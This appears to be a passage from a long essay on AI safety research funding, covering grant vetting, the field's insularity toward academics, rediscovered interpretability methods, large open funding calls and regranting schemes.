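When the harms are small, the filter prevents 400 units of harm but loses 500 units of good on average, because half the time it removes the only project that matters. It would be worth using only if it removed that project less than 40% of the time. When the harms are large, it prevents 3,000 units of harm and loses 1,000 units of good. In that case, even funding nobody would be better than funding everyone.

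The example leaves out the cost of the 95 projects that achieve nothing, which matters a great deal to a fund short of money, as the Long-Term Future Fund was in 2023. Suppose each grant uses money that would have done five units of good elsewhere. With small harms, the total for funding all 100 projects falls from +600 to +100. If the filter also removes most of the useless projects, leaving 20 grants in all, its total falls only from +500 to +400. Filtering then does more good overall, even though it still rejects half the good projects. Chen's argument for light vetting therefore works best when money is plentiful.

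Chen's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unpromising at first. He cited Manifold, a prediction market he helped build. The start-up programme Y Combinator rejected it before Alexander's grants programme funded it.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that in August 2023, the month of Linch's post, four regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its stake would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total. This fits the idea that a few successes can make up for the rest, but Manifund chose the example itself and measured success by what a later funder was willing to pay. Manifund also doesn't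 say that other funders had turned Timaeus down, so the case is not evidence that rejected projects are better than they look.

Neither Chen nor Kaufman had data on how much harm grants do, but a funder can often judge how much damage a particular project could cause. Stein-Perlman advises grantmakers who are short of evaluators to make some grants after little investigation, unless the project could do serious harm beyond wasting the money. By that rule, a fund with money to spare could have funded the academic with the routine idea without investigating much, but it would still have needed to investigate the rumours of misconduct.

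## Academic researchers outside the AI safety community

The Long-Term Future Fund turned down academics who had applied to it. A broader complaint is that AI safety has its own system for training researchers, paying them and publishing their work, and that academics outside this system rarely get a hearing. Celia Ford made this complaint in Transformer's late 2025 report on the field's insularity, calling the system a "parallel universe for knowledge creation". Transformer's primary funder, Open Philanthropy, had renamed itself Coefficient Giving shortly before the report came out.

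Universities constantly vet people and their work, at little cost to AI safety funders. If three conference reviewers each spend three hours on a paper, it gets nine hours of expert scrutiny, about as long as Habryka thought it took to assess a stranger. Reviewers don't judge the author's plans or honesty, so a funder would still have to assess those. But a field short of assessors had good reason to use the vetting that academia already does.

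### A separate way into the field

Much of Ford's evidence is about ties between people and organisations. A small circle of donors with links to effective altruism funds much of the training, including MATS and ARENA, another programme for alignment researchers. The model-testing non-profit METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. By the time of Ford's report, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

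Ties like these make it easy for insiders to share news of jobs and recommend candidates to each other, but they aren't evidence that any academic lost a job or a grant as a result. Ford also acknowledged that academics date each other so often that there is a name for the trouble couples have finding university jobs in the same place.

Ford reported that Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on advanced AI, some of it to universities. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the field's culture, said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that the field's philanthropies had also helped create a grant pool of about $20 million at the US National Science Foundation. This worried her because it pushed contested ideas into institutions that were not prepared for them. She might therefore be alarmed by an increase in university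 funding that would satisfy Ford.

The Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong where many alignment researchers publish, is a more definite barrier. According to Transformer, new members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A professor with a dozen conference papers on alignment may therefore still have to earn that trust by posting on LessWrong.

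Anyone may post on LessWrong, and a good post takes less time than a conference paper, but the site puts off many academics outside the AI safety community. It hosts posts on transhumanism and other subjects that they may not want to be associated with. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, has written there that some established researchers think its users combine great confidence with little knowledge. Academics who want to join the community have to build a reputation on a site that their colleagues may look down on, and their universities are unlikely to count the posts towards promotion.

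### Why some researchers did not publish

The barrier also keeps AI safety work from reaching academics, who can't assess or build on work they never see. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) condenses several conversations with AI safety researchers who worked outside both universities and the large AI companies. Krueger, then at Cambridge, had urged them to write up their work for machine learning conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pressed them, they said they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and then that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

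The researchers' reply that they already worked with everyone who mattered assumes that their network contains nearly everyone worth reaching. The same assumption supports hiring through acquaintances. Krueger objected that people they had never met might have valuable expertise, and the researchers conceded the point and moved on to the practical difficulties. Nobody in his account said that academics were unwelcome, and these researchers seem mostly to have cut themselves off. However, his account is a stylised summary of a few conversations, so it can't show how common these attitudes were.

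Krueger suggested that funders make their money conditional on work that outsiders can read and judge. He also offered an explanation he called cynical, which was that not publishing creates a "moat" around a line of research, because anyone who wants to work on it has to talk to the people already there, who become its gatekeepers. Not publishing also protects them from more skilled competitors, he argued. He added that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, and later explained that he meant the effect of their behaviour, whatever they intended.

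Several readers rejected this. One pointed out that anyone can read the posts online for free without approaching the researchers personally, while many journals charge for access. Another thought that avoiding academic venues would be a poor way to protect a position, because people who do so get less credit and make their ideas easier to steal. This reader found it much more plausible that publishing was not worth the time, or that people exaggerated how long it took because they found it boring. Boredom seems the simplest explanation for much of what Krueger heard. Still, a free post can keep outsiders away if it is full of unfamiliar jargon. One machine learning researcher in the discussion often found LessWrong research harder to understand than academic papers, and had heard the same from others in machine learning who did not know the safety field well.

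The readers also disagreed about how much time publishing takes. One had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. He thought that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference could cut other useful work by half or more. He instead kept in touch with neuroscientists directly, and authors sometimes told him he might be the first person outside their circle to read their paper closely. Another reader replied that he was unusually energetic and that most people who skip writing papers don't make up for it this way.

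The same critic also argued that researchers were wrong to consider only their own gain when deciding whether to publish. Publishing takes the author's time, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who decide this way will publish too little. This is a good argument for Krueger's funding proposal, and it is especially strong for work that academics could use, because they are the least likely to hear about it in conversation.

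A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering to the company. Researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. This also keeps research from reaching academics, but for commercial reasons that have little to do with effective altruism or a shortage of vetting.

Practice has changed since 2023. A later comment on Krueger's post described a significant move towards academic publishing over the following two years. Readers of Ford's report told Transformer that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference, and that training organisations advertise for people outside the community. One reader called Ford's criticism a few years out of date. The readers gave no figures, but academics can at least read and cite the work of scholars who publish at conferences.

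### Rediscovering known methods

Researchers who ignore the academic literature may spend time and grant money on things that others already know. The best-documented complaint of this kind comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that studied language models in similar ways. One came from natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of how computers process human language, and was publishing by 2016. The other, which called its work "mechanistic interpretability", began with research on image models at OpenAI in 2020 and turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members joined from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they were worried about catastrophic risk.

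One example is activation patching, a technique for mapping where a language model handles a piece of information. A researcher gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and records the numbers that one part of the network produces. The researcher then gives it "The Colosseum is in the city of" and replaces that part's numbers with the recorded ones as the model processes the prompt. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The researcher repeats this for each part of the network.

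Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, wrote a popular guide to the field in 2022 that attributed the technique to a paper from that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. A newcomer who relied on the guide would have missed two years of earlier work, including any findings about the technique's limits.

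This is a fairly mild case. The guide credited the wrong paper, but nobody necessarily spent months reinventing the technique, and a reader who followed the reference would still have learned how to use it. The guide's categories are more revealing, because it classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but classed the 2022 paper, which used the technique, as something else. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the label had come to describe the researchers' community more than their methods.

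Probing is a more serious case, because newcomers risked repeating mistakes. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal numbers. NLP researchers were using probes by 2016. They soon found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, so a probe's success might be poor evidence of what the network had learned. They developed better comparisons and ways to test whether the network used the information. In 2023, Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote, "It's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again." Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer mechanistic work with probes and related tools is open to many of the same criticisms, and that recent calls to test these tools by intervening in the network repeat the earlier debate.

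Saphra and Wiegreffe do not count how many papers repeated earlier work, and much of their evidence of frustration consists of social media posts by researchers who felt overlooked and have a stake in who gets the credit. The newcomers also went beyond earlier studies of single components. In 2022 they showed how pairs of components in a language model work together to continue a repeated pattern, a finding that excited the NLP researchers too.

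Mainstream machine learning shares the blame with the AI safety community for the newcomers' neglect of NLP, because it had long treated language as a mere application. Saphra found that, at one of the main machine learning conferences in 2020, over three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. A researcher who moved from image models to language models could have overlooked NLP without any contact with the AI safety community.

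Each group could easily have missed the other's work. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know it existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have assumed NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested. Some members of the alignment community also argued against publishing at all, fearing that the findings would help companies build more dangerous AI. That reason for secrecy is principled, but secrecy also keeps out experts who could have told the community that a result was already known.

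The NLP researchers tried to bring the newcomers in. Yonatan Belinkov, who had helped found the main academic workshop on interpreting language models, publicly asked them to submit papers, and the workshop held a panel with them in 2023. Many of the newcomers still preferred general machine learning conferences or new workshops of their own, and Nanda conceded that they had not made the same effort with the specialised NLP venues. The NLP association's rule about posting papers online before review had also discouraged them, but it was later dropped.

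Money then drew academics towards the newcomers. Funders linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, students were eager to work on it, and established NLP researchers began using the label for their own work. They could join without proving their loyalty to anyone, though they had to adopt the community's terms. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, the danger is that a few funders decide what both academics and insiders study.

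### Academia's own barriers

Defenders of the field reply that academics avoided it first. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and research on extinction risk in general, as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Ahmed, a critic of the field, told Overthink that one of the main things its members seemed to want was a community that would take these subjects seriously without stigmatising them. In 2015, someone who wanted to work on the subject often had little to gain from waiting for a university department's approval.

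Academics' early dismissal of AI safety explains why the separate system arose, but it is a weaker reason for keeping that system closed after attitudes changed. By 2025 Saphra was calling AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. The explanation also does not apply well to the NLP researchers, who were studying language models for their own reasons and whose methods were useful whatever they thought about extinction.

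Academics also judge strangers by where they publish. One reader of *Publish or perish* had shown LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning. Some replied that they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that, which is much like a funder relying on references. Others had a reasonable complaint about clarity. They couldn't tell what an article meant because it wasn't connected to code or mathematics they could check.

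Even arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers post papers before peer review, screens submissions. Its moderators rejected some papers that had been hastily converted from forum posts. They accepted other alignment papers, including two that one commenter had helped rewrite and expand considerably. Outsiders could therefore post on arXiv if they put in the work, but they could not simply upload a blog post and expect academics to find it.

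The complaint that peer review is slow is also partly justified. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is like three years elsewhere. Overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT, a practice that a major machine learning conference has condemned. Reviewers also reject some excellent work, as the study of 1,008 journal articles found. But researchers can post a paper online at once and send it for review afterwards, as machine learning academics routinely do. Delay is therefore a good reason to post before review, but a much weaker reason to skip review altogether. The proposal *An alignment journal* seems to support this view, since it describes peer review as a public good that alignment research has too little of.

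Universities also lack computing power. Ford estimated that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Ford also estimated that the average computer science doctoral student earned about a fifth as much as the median member of OpenAI's technical staff. Many academics could not study the best models closely, because only the companies that built them had full access. Ford added that access varied within the companies and that some employees reported having little more than academics.

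No grantmaker or forum moderator caused this disadvantage, and it explains why some experiments happen only at AI companies. But it doesn't explain why researchers failed to cite earlier papers, which anyone can read without special hardware. Much interpretability research also uses small models that universities can easily run. Funders could have reduced the gap by paying for academics' computing, so the gap partly reflects how they chose to spend their money.

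### What the studies of the field can measure

Most of the evidence so far comes from individuals describing their own experience. Researchers have also studied the field more systematically, but none set out to measure how often it turns away able academics.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Ahmed and four Princeton colleagues published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, examines how the community develops and maintains itself. Ahmed told Overthink that the work began in 2022 with the people and projects that had won grants from the FTX Future Fund, a large EA-linked funder that collapsed the same year. The team also interviewed people in the field, not all of whom identified with effective altruism. Ahmed found most of the interviewees very earnest.

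A study of this kind is useful for showing how a community works. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from it that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, which matches how the Long-Term Future Fund's managers described their own decisions. But a list of one funder's grantees is a poor place to look for people whom funders rejected. Ahmed and colleagues also found members of the community throughout academia, so a university post does not make someone an outsider.

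Insiders have made the same criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about their strategic views and the community's mistakes, and insularity was among the mistakes they named. A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* objected that the 17 were not a representative sample and that many were close to Open Philanthropy. The objection is fair if the interviews are treated as a survey of the field, but those ties make the criticism of insularity more credible, because people close to the main funder had less reason than most to make it.

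In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as biased algorithms. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They used the keywords to label each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped the co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

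The study found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, either safety or ethics. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other in the network, where each step links two people who have written a paper together. With the group labels shuffled at random, the figure was 21.5%. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the share was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this reliance on a few authors comes from the shape of the network and not from the division between safety and ethics.

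The 83.1% probably exaggerates the division too. An author counts as purely safety only if all of their papers in the sample are purely safety, and the same goes for ethics. If a purely safety author and a purely ethics author wrote a paper together, at least one of them would become mixed, so the labels rule out direct collaboration between the two groups. Shuffling the labels removes this constraint, so the real network will tend to look more divided than the shuffled one even if neither group avoids the other.

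Even a perfect measure of co-authorship would show only who works with whom. Ethics and safety researchers might write separately because one side turned down the other's offers to collaborate, because neither side made any, or because they study different things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This suggests that different subjects are not the whole explanation. But the two sides also disagree about priorities. Some ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming, and they may not want to collaborate. It is also normal for specialists to write mostly with each other, and Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomised versions of itself,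 not with other neighbouring fields such as computer vision and robotics.

The biggest limitation of Roytburg and Miller's study, for the complaint about outsiders, is that it includes only conference publications. It leaves out the forum posts and preprints in which much of the insular work appeared. Everyone in its network had already published at an academic conference, and many of the safety authors may have been professors with no ties to the community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample has the opposite problem. Because no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, they took most of their safety papers from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers, which favours people the field already recognises and could easily miss academics it has overlooked.

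Another study, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented to American sociologists in 2026, mapped collaborations within AI safety itself and found that people with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. Academics can therefore enter the field, at least if they have ties to both, but the study mapped only successful collaborations, so it leaves out people whose approaches went unanswered.

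Funders have better evidence in their own files. They could compare how often they accepted applicants with and without community ties who had similar publications. They could also check whether academics apply at all, since receiving no applications from them is a different problem from rejecting them. According to one of Transformer's readers, when the UK government's AI Security Institute offered £15 million in grants to involve traditional academics, it could afford only half of the projects it wanted to fund. This hints at a supply of academic projects worth funding.

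## Funding by networking and funding by open call

In 2022, many of the largest funders in effective altruism (EA) generally did not take applications, so academics and other outsiders generally could not apply to them. In *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, sawyer (2022) quoted Open Philanthropy as expecting to find most of its grants "via proactive searching and networking". Longview Philanthropy and several smaller funders took no general applications either. sawyer wanted funders to take more open applications and to advertise them outside EA. Over the next three years, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the UK government each held a large open call for AI safety research, which provide some evidence of what such calls find.

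### The complaint about personal connections

sawyer had joined the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on existential risk, with EA's values but without being part of its community. In sawyer's view, relying on acquaintance does more damage than losing a few good applicants. People find it harder to notice flaws in the ideas of someone they like, and then harder to point them out. Friends also tend to share a language, a country and a set of skills, so a funder who looks for grantees among friends keeps finding similar people.

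Networks also become less useful as a field grows. A grantmaker who knows 200 people knows 40% of a field of 500 but only 10% of a field of 2,000. sawyer expected EA either to outgrow its networks or to split into smaller circles, and thought that people inside would find this hard to notice. Organisations that rely on personal trust are more vulnerable when someone abuses it. FTX collapsed in a fraud about two months after sawyer listed it among EA's dominant funders, although it had also deceived professional investors with no ties to EA.

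sawyer was least sure of the starting point, that EA relied on connections more than other communities did, and had no data on it. Instead sawyer asked how many physicists live in a group house with the person who evaluates their grants. The Long-Term Future Fund had made a grant to a manager's housemate in 2019, so the question was fair, but it doesn't tell anyone how common such ties were.

Within days sawyer had to make two corrections. A grant manager at the Center on Long-Term Risk pointed out that its fund did take applications and wanted more, and the job board run by 80,000 Hours had started accepting listings. sawyer also did not mention Open Philanthropy's occasional calls on particular subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $14.5 million in grants that April to projects that had answered one. EA's funders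 were therefore more open than the post suggested. Still, sawyer worked in the field and could not tell that the fund took applications, so a stranger was unlikely to find out.

One commenter, Chris Leong, thought that sawyer undervalued shared values and that satisfying critics did not justify the risk of bad hires. sawyer replied that caring about a mission is different from knowing the people who work on it, and that asking applicants to show they care would make bad hires less likely. Employers do sometimes confuse caring about the mission with knowing the people. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, applied twice to a programme that preferred a reference from someone its organiser knew. Raveh was rejected both times, without learning whether the reference had mattered.

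In the main reply, David Manheim thought that EA relied less on personal connections than most major philanthropy. In his experience, academic funders favour applicants with qualifications from elite institutions and training in how to write applications and appeal to the people who judge them. In EA, he thought, a stranger could get attention and perhaps money by posting something useful on the EA Forum. He thought people used to other credentials saw EA as more exclusive than it was, mostly because they had not looked at the community before applying.

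Manheim was drawing on personal experience, and nobody in the discussion had figures to test his claim. sawyer accepted that Manheim might be right but thought EA should try to rely less on connections anyway. The comparison is also of limited use for judging missed talent, because two equally strict filters can miss different people. A professor with academic credentials would still have to build a reputation on a forum, while a self-taught researcher with excellent forum posts would still need the credentials. A field with both kinds of funder would miss fewer people than a field with only one.

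### Three large open calls

In late 2023, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, an open call in which it and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, offered $10 million for research on the safety of AI systems much smarter than people. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

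Open Philanthropy followed in early 2025 with its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which set aside roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and offered start-up money for new academic labs. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. It then invited full proposals from the people it wanted to investigate and aimed to decide in about two months. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would usually be enough.

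Open Philanthropy's request for proposals listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for three of the areas, including conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Proposals in these three areas may well be the hardest to judge, but the call was less open to ideas the evaluators didn't know than to new applicants.

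The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. In its government listing, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI welcomed everyone from experts to people "just beginning to explore" the research areas. The total had risen to £27 million by early 2026, when UK AISI announced its first awards. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

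| | Superalignment Fast Grants | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million offered | about $40 million planned | £27 million |
| Applications | no known figure | no known figure | more than 800 |
| Awards | no known figure | no known figure | 60 |
| Acceptance rate | unknown | unknown | at most 7.5% |
| Review | short application, answer within four weeks | 300 words, then a full proposal and a call or longer discussion | first assessment, shortlist, expert reviewers, board |
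| Evaluators' time | no known figure | no known figure | no known figure |
| Share of academics or newcomers | no known figure | no known figure | no known figure |

The gaps in the table are a problem for both sides of the argument. All three funders invited newcomers, but none appears to have published how many it funded. UK AISI published the full list of awardees, so anyone could count the universities, but identifying newcomers to the field would require checking each person's earlier work.

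OpenAI's call left the smallest record of what it funded. At $100,000 to $2 million per grant, its $10 million would pay for between five and 100 grants. BTW Media's *OpenAI created a team to control 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Superalignment team did pass millions of dollars to outside researchers. But the team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and that month Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it. The team was therefore in a poor position to follow up on its grantees. In its answers to applicants' questions, OpenAI had required grantees to make their results public, so the work is probably available to anyone willing to collect it.

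Only the total for all of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants is public, not the amount awarded through the call. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that this giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and says that the call helped. Some of the call's money went to people the funder already knew well. For example, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists $1.1 million for the established AI safety group Redwood Research to work with outside researchers. Academics won grants too. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, received two, according to a university notice reproduced by the grants database Granted AI.

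### How much vetting an open call takes

None of the funders published the hours its evaluators spent, but the Coefficient figures allow a rough estimate. The technical safety team had three grantmakers in late 2025. If they alone handled 200 grants, each handled about 67, which allows about 27 hours per grant in an 1,800-hour working year. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025), one of the three, reports spending most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. If his colleagues did the same, fewer than 14 hours remained for each grant, including time spent on rejected proposals. Advisers and other staff may have added some hours, but the team was smaller for part of the year.

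That is close to the five to ten extra hours Habryka thought it took to judge a stranger. So Coefficient could give away far more money than the Long-Term Future Fund while giving each grant about the same attention, mainly because its grants were larger.

A similar calculation for the Alignment Project has to assume the hours. If staff spent half an hour on each of 800 first applications and ten hours on each of the 101 full ones, vetting took about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. At the $85 an hour that one commenter used for the Long-Term Future Fund, this would cost about $120,000, a third of one per cent of the money awarded. Even with senior specialists, who cost several times more, vetting would be a very small part of the budget, and the difficulty is finding 35 weeks of the right people's time.

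Coefficient Giving did not have enough grantmakers. In a late 2025 job notice, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, it wrote that the team had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. With more staff, the team might reopen the call and perhaps keep it open permanently. This supports the defenders' claim that assessors were scarce, but it also shows that the team was setting aside proposals it considered promising. According to the chief executive's letter, the main shortages at the start of the year had been money and talent. The call supplied more money, and the shortage of grantmakers then mattered more.

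Some of the limit was also within the funder's control. Coefficient changed how it approved grants under the call so that the team could move faster, and other teams are considering similar changes. If the change let three people make more grants, the old procedure had contributed to the shortage.

Anyone can apply to an open call, but ideas that are hard to evaluate can still be at a disadvantage. Scott Alexander's grants programme received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42, or 6.4%. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander told unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas, and that he had turned some down because he could not evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable. He also cited a lack of money and conflicts of interest.

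### Did the calls find overlooked people?

More than 800 applications to one programme show that many researchers wanted money for alignment work, but not that their proposals were good. UK AISI called the interest extraordinary and was encouraged by its scale and breadth, but didn't estimate how many applications deserved funding. The low acceptance rate is little evidence of their quality either way, because a funder with £27 million will reject most of 800 applicants however good they are. In an earlier programme, described in its *Strengthening AI resilience*, UK AISI funded 20 of more than 300 applications, a similar share.

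The awards are better evidence, because expert reviewers read the full proposals and found 60 that they thought worth funding. One of Transformer's readers said the original £15 million would pay for only about half of the projects UK AISI wanted to support. The budget then grew by 80%. If the reader was right, money limited the number of awards, because the reviewers had found more good proposals than they could afford. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone worth funding was already in the large funders' networks.

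But a researcher outside those networks hasn't necessarily been overlooked. The projects UK AISI chose to highlight include one led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists with named chairs at Yale and MIT, and one by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Perhaps no AI safety funder had considered them, or perhaps they had no interest in alignment until recently. In the second case, the call attracted new talent, which is valuable, but it didn't correct an earlier mistake by funders.

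These are also some of the most eminent people in their fields. A third highlighted project belongs to LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI. Funders tend to publicise famous grantees, so the other 57 may be quite different. Still, the examples fit Manheim's point that academic funding replaces connections with credentials. UK AISI scored applicants on their team's ability, and an assessor with little time will take a professorship at Yale as a sign of it.

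The rules favoured institutions as well. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists researchers based at universities, non-profits and companies as eligible, which suggests that an independent researcher would first have needed a host. UK AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after grantees had reported on their milestones, and someone with no savings can't wait for the money as a university can. The Long-Term Future Fund gave much of its money to such people, although it relied on personal acquaintance.

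A 300-word form takes little time to complete, which helps people with full-time jobs, but it gives the assessor only a sketch of the idea. The applicant's name, employer and earlier papers may then influence the decision more than they would beside a ten-page plan. The form also favours people who already know which problems the funder cares about. OpenAI advised applicants to explain crisply why their work mattered for alignment, which an insider can do in two sentences but a newcomer may need help with. Open Philanthropy reduced this problem by explaining its reasons for each research area at length and inviting some applicants to revise and resubmit.

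Mendel, who works at Coefficient, wrote that the team had tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. Tripling its spending should have lowered that average if the funder had already supported most of the good projects. One of Mendel's colleagues added in the comments that he had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

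This is probably the best evidence from any of the calls that a funder had been missing able people, but it has weaknesses. Both grantmakers were recruiting for their own team. They made their judgement within months of the grants, before most grantees could have finished anything. AI systems were also improving quickly, which made experimental safety work more tractable in 2025, according to the chief executive's letter. Returns might therefore have held up even with a weaker pool. Much of the extra money may also have gone to expanding groups the funder already supported, such as Redwood and Apollo Research.

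Only grantees' later output can show whether the reviewers were right, and none of the three funders appears to have published an assessment of it. The most detailed success story comes from outside the calls. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something bigger. They founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. It was accepted by the start-up programme Y Combinator and then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group. Those results reflect investors' opinions of a young company and don't yet show that it has made AI safer.

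The story also supports talking with applicants over relying on forms. An assessor who could only accept or reject the request would have funded one experiment. The founders say they would probably not have been so ambitious without the grant. An open call can lead to such conversations, but only if the funder has people with time for them.

UK AISI could test its own selection by following up the 41 applicants it shortlisted but did not fund. The roughly 700 it rejected at the first stage matter more, since each of their applications probably got the least attention. Assessing a random 20 of those 700 for ten hours each would take 200 hours.

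Outsiders' access to the field's money also depends on when they look for it. The Fast Grants were a single round. Open Philanthropy's call closed in April 2025, with a grace period until July, mainly for people it had asked to resubmit. When UK AISI announced the 60 awards, it said that applications for a second round would open that summer. It later wrote on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who became interested in alignment in the autumn of 2025 would have missed all three. Timing matters less for insiders because they can ask a grantmaker directly, as Gross did. Some programmes stay open longer. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* took applications until further notice, but it was mainly for training and similar groundwork,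 not for research itself.

### Regranting

Regranting is a compromise between funding through one's own network and funding by open call. The funder gives budgets to regrantors who each already know some part of the field, and it has to judge only those regrantors. Manifund helped start Timaeus this way.

Regranting can also draw on experts who would not become full-time grantmakers. One commenter on Mendel's post thought that most of Coefficient's grantmakers lacked a deep understanding of the hardest problems in alignment, and had sent Coefficient a list of about ten people who they believed had it. Many of them were interested in regranting but did not want to give up their research. Regranting part-time would also suit people with full-time jobs, whom Habryka had struggled to recruit as fund managers in 2019.

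Open Philanthropy similarly delegated grantmaking when it gave $12 million to FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, to support academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI explains in *Grantmaking* that "due to limited evaluation capacity" it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, though it plans public calls. Open Philanthropy therefore left the vetting to FAR.AI, which left the first part to nominators, so a researcher whom no nominator knows cannot apply.

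Critics of networks might be surprised by FAR.AI's grantees, who include researchers at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich and work on subjects close to mainstream machine learning, such as defending language models against attacks. Nominators with academic contacts can evidently reach academics, but they are less likely to reach someone at a university where they know nobody.

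How far regranting widens the search depends on who the regrantors are. Suppose a funder would like to support 1,000 able people and has ten regrantors who each know 50 of them. If the regrantors' contacts never overlap, they can reach 500 people. If each knows a random 50, they reach about 400. But if all ten belong to the same community of 100 able people, they can reach at most 100, and adding ten more regrantors from that community won't raise that limit. A funder that picks its friends as regrantors may therefore save a good deal of time but discover hardly anyone new.

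The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts open applications but divides the judging among three separate tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). An organisation's total is the sum of what the three tracks and a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" recommend, so a project can win money even if only one track recommends it. Applicants approved for a speculation grant, a quicker grant that comes before the main round, are guaranteed consideration in every track. Unusual projects therefore do not have to please everyone, a requirement that worried the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, and applicants do not have to know a recommender to enter.

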